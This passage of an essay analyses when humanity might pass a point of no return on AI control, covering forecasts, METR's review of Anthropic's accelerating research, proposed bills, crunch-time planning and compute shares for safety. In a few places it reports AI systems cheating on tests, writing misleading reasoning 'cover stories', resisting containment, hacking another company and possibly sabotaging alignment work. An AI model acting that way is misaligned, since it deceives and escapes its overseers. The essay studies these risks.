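Two founders of Google DeepMind expect human-level AI much sooner. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. Todd found that developments that company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's forecast, it would take two to nine years.

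Both men were forecasting a capability. Other prominent researchers have talked about the danger directly, but with less precise dates. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Christiano came closer to forecasting the point of no return. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

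### Why the point of no return is hard to bet on

A study of about a million resolved questions found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). However, the study covered only questions whose answers could be checked.

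People may not notice when humanity passes the point of no return, and afterwards there may be nobody to pay those who bet on it. Suppose a contract pays $100 if humanity passes the point by 2030. A trader who thinks this has a 20% chance should value the contract at $20. If she also thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone would recognise the event and be able to pay her, the contract is worth $2 to her. An observer who took that price as a probability would conclude that the risk was 2%.

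The date when humans lose control also depends on what people could have done, and nobody will see the results of the options they didn't take. Forecasters can still answer conditional questions, as eight experts and ten superforecasters did in a pilot described in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

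An accurate conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is obviously dangerous, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 40% without government restrictions and 30% with them. Otherwise, the risk is 4% without restrictions and 3% with them. Restrictions cut the risk by a quarter in both cases. But if governments are 90% likely to restrict dangerous AI and only 10% likely to restrict safer AI, the chance of catastrophe is about 27% given restrictions and 8% given none. A reader could wrongly conclude from these forecasts that restrictions greatly increase the risk.

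LEAP avoids some of these problems by asking what its members will later believe, but the answer is not necessarily a probability of the event. The first LEAP report gave 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but experts had predicted, on average, that 23% of panelists would say AI had followed the rapid scenario. If everyone were certain that exactly 23 out of 100 panelists would say so, the chance of a majority saying so would be zero. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, as recorded in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

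### A question with an answer

A forecaster could instead ask about a visible failure of control, for example:

> Will an AI developer or a government publicly confirm by 31 December 2030 that it ordered every copy of an AI system shut down, and that some copies were still running 30 days later without any person knowingly operating them?

People could settle this question with a public statement, and a yes wouldn't stop anyone from paying out bets. The condition about people knowingly operating the copies excludes models that anyone can download and run.

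The question would still miss most of the ways people could lose control. In the scenario with competing AIs, it would resolve as yes, but more than a month after the theft that ended people's last good chance to keep control. It would resolve as no in the racing ending of AI 2027, where nobody orders a shutdown, and also if people gradually handed over their institutions to AI. A yes could be a false alarm, since a weak system might survive on a few forgotten servers without threatening anyone.

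Small differences in wording matter too. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models had already been released. Someone tracking only the official answer would have missed the kind of government intervention the question was meant to detect.

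### Simulation exercises

Simulations let people explore choices that a yes-or-no question leaves out. Players in Intelligence Rising, in the AI Futures Project's tabletop game and in exercises by the think tank RAND take roles such as companies, governments or AI systems. They respond to events and to each other, and facilitators decide the outcomes.

Simulation exercises are useful for finding out how a plan might fail. A team playing a government may discover that it can't check a rival's promise, or can't tell whether its own company is hiding something. The date on which players lose control is much weaker evidence, because it depends on the facilitators' rules. Suppose AI makes research twice as fast at the start of the game, and the facilitators decide that it escapes control when it makes research 16 times as fast. If the speed-up doubles every three months, the players lose control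 after nine months, but if it doubles every six months, they lose control after 18, even if they make the same decisions in both games.

The results also depend on who plays. A writer for Understanding AI joined a role-playing exercise that Kokotajlo ran at a conference in Berkeley, where many of the attendees already expected AI to become extremely powerful. Such players may recognise a warning sign faster than real officials would, or they may race because they expect everyone else to. Players also face no voters, lawsuits or lost wages. Facilitators could learn more by running the same game with different speeds of progress and different kinds of players. If players who slowed down kept control in most versions of the game, that would be some evidence for slowing down, though it wouldn't show by what year they had to start.

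## What AI companies, governments and economic data show in 2025 and 2026

Surveys and games depend on what people expect AI to do, but forecasters can also look at what has already happened. The point of no return depends on how fast dangerous capability is approaching and how fast people can respond. Suppose AI will be able to escape human control in two years and an effective response takes 18 months. People then have six months to start responding. If AI begins to improve twice as fast, the two years shrink to one, and people would have needed to start six months ago.

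### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best evidence on the first speed comes from a single company, Anthropic. From August to October 2026, it let METR staff study its internal data and interview about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that November. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team wasn't unanimous, and METR wrote that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

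METR bases its public case mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives results for the period since October 2025.

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
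| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger than it was.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the released models are consistent with the old rate of progress, apart from a single jump when Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. METR saw the unreleased models' scores but did not test the models itself.

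METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. Most of this help still depends on people. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. AI couldn't yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers saw "signs of life".

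In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers to double the pace of progress. Capability in her model depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. If better methods supplied a share f of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve

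k = 1 + 1/f

times as fast to double the total. If f is a half, k is 3, and if f is two-thirds, k is 2.5.

Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement through labour alone takes nine times as much labour (3²). Allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times for each researcher. Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 12 in informal polls, though METR treated these as very loose evidence. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

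That extrapolation assumes that nothing will slow progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers. They are good evidence that AI is improving faster than before at programming and mathematics, but they don't measure whether it could deceive its developers for months or win over a government.

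### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly methods are improving, and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what it had seen.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious for anyone worried about running out of time, because publishing a secret that speeds up every developer would bring dangerous AI closer. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking how much time is left. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the evidence, which would let at least some people outside the company see it without revealing it to rivals.

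Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have provided evidence on the second speed. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic devotes as little of its computing power to safety as OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

Outside reviews also arrive late. Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to 15 July, and METR published reviews of two of the report's sections on 20 October and 5 November, about 14 and 16 weeks after that cutoff. If Anthropic were progressing at twice its old pace, by the second review it would have made as much progress as it used to make in about 32 weeks.

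### The threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the twofold threshold.

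In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

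Anyone who wants to act before a point of no return needs a warning based on expectations, because it can come before the danger does. But this threshold concerns the pace of research, and a company could pass it years before losing control of anything, or lose control of a system without ever passing it. It's also unclear in which month Anthropic crossed it, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial when reasonable analyses of the benchmarks range from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic can't date a numerical threshold it wrote itself, forecasters should expect to date a point of no return much less precisely.

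### Low risk because of limited capability

METR's other assessment, from October, was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models had been low in July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

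The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways its own argument could fail: models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, they might recognise tests more often, and their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

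METR had reached a similar position in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe but thought the report didn't show it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in any important field.

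This is good evidence that Anthropic's models couldn't have taken control in the middle of 2026. It doesn't show that every group still had a chance to change the outcome, since people can lose political influence while AI is still weak. The faster AI improves, the sooner this evidence will stop being reassuring. Safeguards that would work on a highly capable AI would provide more lasting reassurance, but METR didn't find that Anthropic had them.

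Evaluators may also find it harder to tell when the protection has gone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If every new model passes a test, evaluators can't use it to measure how much better the latest one is.

### Employees who doubt that the models are safe

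Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

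The sources described two technical problems that make people less likely to notice misalignment in time. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models show less of their reasoning and sometimes write a misleading "cover story".

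With more than two dozen sources, the concern is probably not limited to a few unhappy employees. But the sources are unnamed, and worried employees have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a journalist. Also, ordinary security might easily stop a model that is hard to contain in a test, or the model might escape but be unable to do much. Outsiders would need details of the tests to judge these possibilities.

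The companies' replies are some evidence that they can slow down. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Neither reply shows that a company would accept a year's delay, or keep delaying while a rival caught up.

One option under debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop the public from misusing them, but Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI that helps its researchers, and that help would continue if the models weren't released. Outsiders would see even less of what the companies could do and have less warning.

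### Bills that would take time to start

Congress has shown it can at least pay attention quickly. In July, an OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and by 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, was testifying by invitation at a Senate hearing on "rogue AI". In his testimony (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*), he welcomed the growing interest and urged policymakers to learn what people have observed AI systems doing.

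Laws take longer. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
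- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The third proposal comes closest to dealing with the acceleration that METR found, but its timing is a problem. If it became law on 1 January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to take over AI research from people in 2027. Even if progress got no faster than METR's estimate of twice the old pace, AI would advance as much in those 18 months as it used to in three years. An approval rule like Schiff's could start sooner, but it could still miss a system that a company never releases.

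A government can act in less than eighteen months. In June, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models without waiting for any of these bills, and Congress could shorten the delay if an accident frightened enough people. The bills are therefore evidence of how long ordinary, planned regulation takes. An emergency order can be much faster, but officials would need to know which systems to stop and how to check that a company had complied. Government evaluators already working inside the companies could help with both.

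AI companies also try to influence what Congress passes. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. The three proposals in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place, so states could act earlier than the federal government.

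### Revenue, computing power and world growth

AI companies are growing much faster than the world economy. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion, based on its May sales. In November the magazine reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

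Computing power has grown more slowly than revenue. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from sixfold in 2023. Another Epoch AI report estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips.

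| Measure | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| Leading AI companies' revenue, 2025 | 4.7 times |
| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, 2025 to 2026 | 12 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Capacity to run AI agents, to mid-2026 | 4.6 times |
| World economy, IMF's July projection for 2026 | 1.03 times |

These figures are compatible because AI companies are still tiny compared with the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together had yearly revenue of about $100 billion by July, which is less than 0.1% of the more than $100 trillion the world produces each year.

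This is close to the starting point of the earlier example in which an AI sector quadruples every year. If that example's first year began in mid-2026, world growth would first pass 9%, Kokotajlo's standard for a speed-up, in the year starting in mid-2029. Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's contribution, because customers may gain much more than they pay, and much of the money goes straight to chip makers. Revenue also may not keep quadrupling every year. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, although even 47% a quarter would more than quadruple its revenue in a year.

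### Whether capability is running ahead of growth

In 2026, AI is improving quickly and AI companies are using it to build better AI, but world economic growth is still about 3%. This fits the first part of Kokotajlo's argument that growth may respond too slowly to give warning of a point of no return.

But Christiano's view that valuable systems will come before dangerous ones also fits the evidence, since Anthropic's revenue shows that customers already find today's AI valuable. He didn't expect world growth to jump while the AI industry was still less than a thousandth of the economy. If 3% growth in 2026 had a 95% chance under Kokotajlo's view and a 90% chance under Christiano's, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Kokotajlo's about a 51% chance.

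The figures also don't measure the kind of capability that Kokotajlo had in mind. An AI that makes Anthropic's researchers ten times faster has great strategic importance for the company, but METR's reviewers thought the July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe because they were still too limited. AI capability has advanced faster than economic growth, but nobody has shown that it is enough to cause a point of no return.

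Investors have reacted to AI much faster than the economy has, as Kokotajlo agreed they might. However, they are reacting to expected profits rather than to danger. Anthropic's value rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to Fortune and the Associated Press.

Evidence from the next few years could better show which of the two views is right. If AI takes over most AI research while the world economy is still growing at 3 or 4%, a long gap between strategic capability and faster growth will seem much more plausible. If growth reaches 9% while people still do the most important research, Christiano's order will look more likely. In the first case, though, people may have little time left to act on the evidence when it arrives.

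## Crunch time as a planning idea

If the clearest evidence about AI arrives shortly before the point of no return, people trying to prevent a catastrophe may have to do a lot of work quickly. They call this period crunch time. They expect it to come shortly before companies deploy the critical systems, when many important decisions about AI are concentrated and people can still influence them. Someone who expects crunch time can spend the years before it preparing rather than trying to solve the whole problem early.

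### Preparing for the last few years

AI safety researchers sometimes say that most useful alignment work will happen in the last few years before dangerous AI. In 2021, one of them asked on LessWrong what to do in the meantime if that is true. The answer was to equip whoever will be doing the work then, whether today's researchers or their successors.

Above all, they would need access to the leading AI systems and a way to get their results built into those systems before deployment. In 2021 much alignment research was abstract, partly because researchers had no powerful systems to experiment on, but near the end they could test their methods on close relatives of the dangerous systems and build theories from the results. They should have learned the relevant fields by then, and they should be good at picking up new research tools, since a new one might appear every month.

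Other preparations are personal. People under pressure tend to keep working after more hours stop helping, so researchers should find out now how much rest makes them most productive. For a week or a month each year, they could buy anything that might help them work, such as a full-time assistant to discuss ideas with, to learn what would be worth paying for in an emergency. They also need to stay steady enough to make hard decisions without deceiving themselves, becoming frantic or giving up.

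In reply, one person suggested fire drills. A group would pretend, for example, that DeepMind had just announced a machine that could pass for human in conversation and would demonstrate it in a week, that two journalists wanted interviews, and that an emergency meeting was set for five o'clock. Another reader asked who would declare crunch time, and on what evidence. If nobody settles this beforehand, people could spend much of crunch time arguing about whether it has begun. Anthropic had trouble saying when it had crossed its own threshold for accelerated progress, which suggests that this is a real danger.

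The advice about tools and access has held up well. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used AI agents only modestly in January 2026 but was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August. The same amount would cost an outside researcher more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, and the best models might not be for sale.

### Decisions spread over time

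Crunch time is easier to analyse as a pattern of decisions. Some decisions affect the outcome more than others, and some are easier to influence. Suppose one decision changes the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and a group has a 1% chance of swinging it. A second decision changes the chance by 4 points, but the group has a 10% chance of swinging it. The group can expect to reduce the risk by 0.2 points by working on the first decision and by 0.4 points by working on the second.

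Nobody knows how these opportunities are spread over time. They may form a single peak, as in AI 2027, where nearly everything depends on a few months. A group that expects this should build up money, skills and contacts, then use them all when the peak arrives. If there are several peaks, using everything on the first would be a mistake. In the AI 2040 scenario, for instance, governments would face a second set of urgent decisions if the agreement between the United States and China broke down.

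Opportunities could also decline slowly, for example if people gradually handed their institutions over to AI. A group waiting for crunch time would then lose some influence every year, and crunch time would never come. Or opportunities may already have peaked, perhaps when companies and governments chose to race. In that case the group has little reason to save resources for later and should work on the best opportunities that remain.

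Even a single peak could last a day or five years, and could involve one person's decision or the decisions of thousands. It could also come at different times for officials in Washington and researchers in AI companies.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated that about 15% of the importance lies in decisions made before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. That is roughly 7% a year at first, then 6% and 5%, with no clear peak. But an average over many possible futures can be nearly flat even if every one of them contains a crunch time. For example, if a one-year peak were equally likely to come in each of the next ten years, the average would be 10% in every year.

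The estimate also leaves out how much influence a particular group has. Early decisions may be easier to influence because fewer people are working on them. If a group has three times as much influence before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036, about 44% of its opportunities come before 2029 rather than 15%.

The term "crunch time" is useful if it helps many people change what they are doing at the same time, which requires them to recognise the period while they are in it. Someone whose estimate of the probability that crunch time has begun jumps from 5% to 65% has a clear reason to act, unlike someone whose estimate stays at 48% for years. The key evidence may also be a company secret, which would make the period harder to recognise.

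### When to stop preparing

Crunch time can also be defined as the period when the direct effects of work matter more than gaining a better position. Gaining position means raising money, training, recruiting or winning influence, all of which bring benefits later. Suppose a year of training would make a researcher 50% more productive. The training is worthwhile only if she has more than three years left, including the training year, so her crunch time begins when she has three years left.

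Even if influence declines slowly, with no concentrated period of decisions, there comes a time when further preparation is no longer worthwhile. The definition therefore gives people a practical rule even if events never speed up, but the date differs from person to person, depending on what each could still do to prepare.

### Whether a month is worth more near the end

In a 2023 analysis of slowing AI, one researcher gives several reasons why extra time may be worth more in crunch time. Safety researchers would have more powerful AI to help them and a better idea of what the critical systems look like. Governments and companies would probably be more aware of the danger. A developer could also spend the time making the critical model safe, which it can't do before the model exists.

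Some of the changes could make time near the end less valuable. More people will be trying to influence AI, so each may have less effect, and the world may be more confusing. The analysis concludes that time near the end is still broadly more valuable, but that the size of the difference is unclear and depends on the goal. The difference also depends heavily on whether people realise they are near the end.

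People can usually gain time now without giving up the chance to gain more later. A law that slows dangerous AI this year probably makes a similar law more likely in future. The main exception is a leading company's head start. If the company is six months ahead and pauses for two months now, it can pause for only four more before a rival catches up.

A rule can also use up this lead. A temporary ban on the largest training runs would stop the leading companies while others caught up, whereas more expensive computing power would slow them all by about the same amount. A rule that ends suddenly could also shorten crunch time, when people most need time. Suppose a company would have increased its training compute tenfold each year, but a law limits it to doubling. After two years, it would be using 4 times its starting compute instead of 100 times. If the law then lapsed and the chips were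 available, the company could increase its compute up to 25-fold at once.

### Using AI to make AI safe

AI companies now plan to use AI for much of the safety work during crunch time. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and writes that this system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes building such a system and "iterating with it on the alignment problem". Anthropic thinks AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

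Cotra discussed this plan in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025. She said that once AI automates AI research, progress that would otherwise take decades might take a year or two. At first, AI might be very useful but not yet very dangerous. She argued that people should then move as much AI labour as they can from improving AI to protecting against it. Besides alignment, she would have AI find and repair weaknesses in critical software, prepare defences against engineered diseases and help people reach agreements.

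The plan depends on a window between AI becoming useful and becoming uncontrollable. Cotra thinks this window needs to last at least six months to a year, and that people need to notice it coming. If it lasted only days or weeks, there would be no time to redirect anything. The plan could also fail if AI became brilliant at AI research but remained poor at everything else. Some defences, such as stockpiling protective equipment, require slow physical work, so she would start on those early.

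A further problem is that a misaligned AI would have reason to do bad work on alignment research and on any defence that might later be used against it. Checking all of its work would slow everyone down, but not checking could let it gain power. Cotra is fairly optimistic that developers can get useful work out of early systems they don't fully trust.

Experiments in 2026 give her some support. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using a much weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. After five more days, the AI researchers had closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. But their best method brought no statistically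 significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model, and some of the AI researchers tried to cheat.

In August, Anthropic reported a result closer to what the plan requires. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, the weaker model found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, these scores come from existing tests for known problems, so they don't show whether AI can find a failure nobody has thought to test for. A misaligned superintelligence might fail in that way.

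### How much AI labour would go to safety

Cotra thinks the most likely reason for failure is that companies won't make the switch. They say AI will help with safety, but she found no figures for how much of their AI labour they would devote to it at that stage. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign 100 of them to safety. That could be more safety work than it had ever done, but it would be only 0.1% of the total while everything else sped up.

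OpenAI once pledged 20% of its compute to aligning superintelligence, according to ConductAtlas. Its September plans give no share for safety. Anthropic published a figure that month alongside its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in one week of July. That is far better than 0.1%, but it covers only that week and isn't a commitment for crunch time. Anthropic's public safety roadmap doesn't commit to a share either.

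Companies will find a sudden change difficult, so Cotra would like them to raise the share steadily as AI improves. A company that started at 6% and doubled its share every two months would take six months to reach 48%, which is half the window if the window lasts a year.

Moving the compute itself can be quick. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the computing power going to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. With no rule about where the freed compute should go, researchers used about 85% of it for experiments on other models.

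Governments could require a minimum share for safety research, though Cotra pointed out that someone would have to decide what counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose treating most doubtful cases as capabilities work, because a company could relabel its projects to get around a looser rule. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job for auditors. In their example, the share going to capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. They argue that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

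LessWrong user ptd (2026) makes a more modest proposal in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The ECI in the title is an index that combines many benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on it. ptd says 25% wouldn't be enough, since AI at 205 would be close to matching top experts at nearly everything, but hopes that a commitment companies might accept would set a precedent for stricter ones.

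Companies may object that they can't promise safety a share of their compute before they know which safety methods will work. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that promising early has little downside in his model, unless safety work also makes AI more capable. That exception matters because Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to general progress in AI. Gan also finds that moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These probabilities depend on his assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

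Cotra would combine the plan with slowing down. She would rather stretch a one-year transition over ten or twenty years, moving forward in small steps instead of pausing and then jumping ahead. She thinks people should use the extra time to put AI to work on defence.

### Whether late work replaces early work

If AI will do most of the safety research in crunch time, the research people do today may seem hardly worth the effort. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* argues that this depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If H is what people contribute and A is what AI contributes, the total could be

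R = H + A

or

R = H × A

If people contribute 10 units and AI contributes 1,000, doubling the human contribution in the additive model raises the total from 1,010 to 1,020, or about 1%. In the multiplicative model, it doubles the total, because people who understand more can direct more AI researchers and judge their results.

Anthropic's April experiment doesn't fit either model well. People chose the problem, built the scoring system and disqualified results obtained by cheating. The results would have meant little without this work. But when people prescribed a detailed workflow, the AIs doing the research did much worse. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluating results rather than thinking of ideas. If so, early human work multiplies later AI work mostly when it helps people tell good research from bad.

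A commenter on the essay reached a similar conclusion. They said that studying a particular problem now could make someone better at supervising AI work on it later. But they thought it would help more to develop general ways of overseeing AI, because these would let developers safely use more powerful systems on everyone's problems. The essay's author replied that nobody can yet measure how much safer such oversight makes a system, and that finding out would take the kind of fundamental research the commenter ranked lower. The commenter also recommended starting early on work that AI won't speed up much, such as policy and very conceptual questions.

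### How crunch time ends

A group's crunch time ends once it passes its point of no return. Important decisions may follow, but the group can no longer do much to influence them. Crunch time can also end well, if people make AI safe or agree to slow it down for long enough. A group can also reach its point of no return without having a crunch time, if its influence declines gradually.

People who plan to use AI labour for safety should therefore measure their window from when AI becomes useful until their own point of no return, not until superintelligence arrives. For the safety researchers in AI 2027, that window lasts only from August to October 2027. If their company had doubled its safety share every two months, starting from 6% in August, the share would have reached only 12% by October.

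## What an earlier deadline changes in careers, research and policy

Like the safety researchers in AI 2027, people who choose a degree, a research programme or a campaign can find that they started too late. A project helps only if it takes effect before the point of no return, so

latest start = point of no return − lead time

Suppose, for illustration, that the point of no return falls at the start of 2031 and transformative AI arrives at the start of 2034. A project that takes three years must start by the beginning of 2028 to finish before the point of no return. One that takes six years had to start by the beginning of 2025, so it is already too late, but someone planning around transformative AI would think they still had a year to decide.

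### A worked example with uncertain dates

Nobody knows either date, so a planner has to work with probabilities. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The chance that the point of no return comes within one year is 10%, within three years 40% and within six years 70%. For transformative AI, the chances are 5%, 20% and 45%. The table shows each project's value if it finishes in time, multiplied by the chance that it does.

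| Project | Value if in time | Chance before point of no return | Expected value | Chance before transformative AI | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising officials, 1 year | 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Research programme, 3 years | 14 | 60% | 8.4 | 80% | 11.2 |
| Degree, 6 years | 22 | 30% | 6.6 | 55% | 12.1 |

Someone who plans around the arrival of transformative AI would put getting a degree first and advising officials last, but would reverse that order if they planned around the point of no return.

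For the degree to be a better choice than advising officials, it has to be worth 1.7 times as much if the deadline is transformative AI, and three times as much if the deadline is the point of no return. The choice of deadline therefore changes the decision only when the degree's value falls between those two figures.

If the two sets of probabilities are swapped, transformative AI tends to come first. The degree then has a 55% chance of being finished before the point of no return and is again the best choice, with an expected value of 12.1. Someone who still treated transformative AI as the deadline would wrongly give up on the degree and advise officials instead.

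However, the degree may not recover all of its value. Toby Ord warns in Forethought's essay that transformative AI is likely to disrupt plans whose results come after it arrives. Suppose the point of no return always follows transformative AI, and a project that finishes between the two keeps half its value. The expected values are then about 9.3 for advising officials, 9.8 for the research programme and 9.4 for the degree, so the choice makes little difference.

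### Long degrees and slow careers

Kokotajlo wrote his 2020 post partly for people planning careers. One reader concluded that spending several years on fairly unimportant work to get credentials was a bad idea, and that this ruled out most plans for graduate school.

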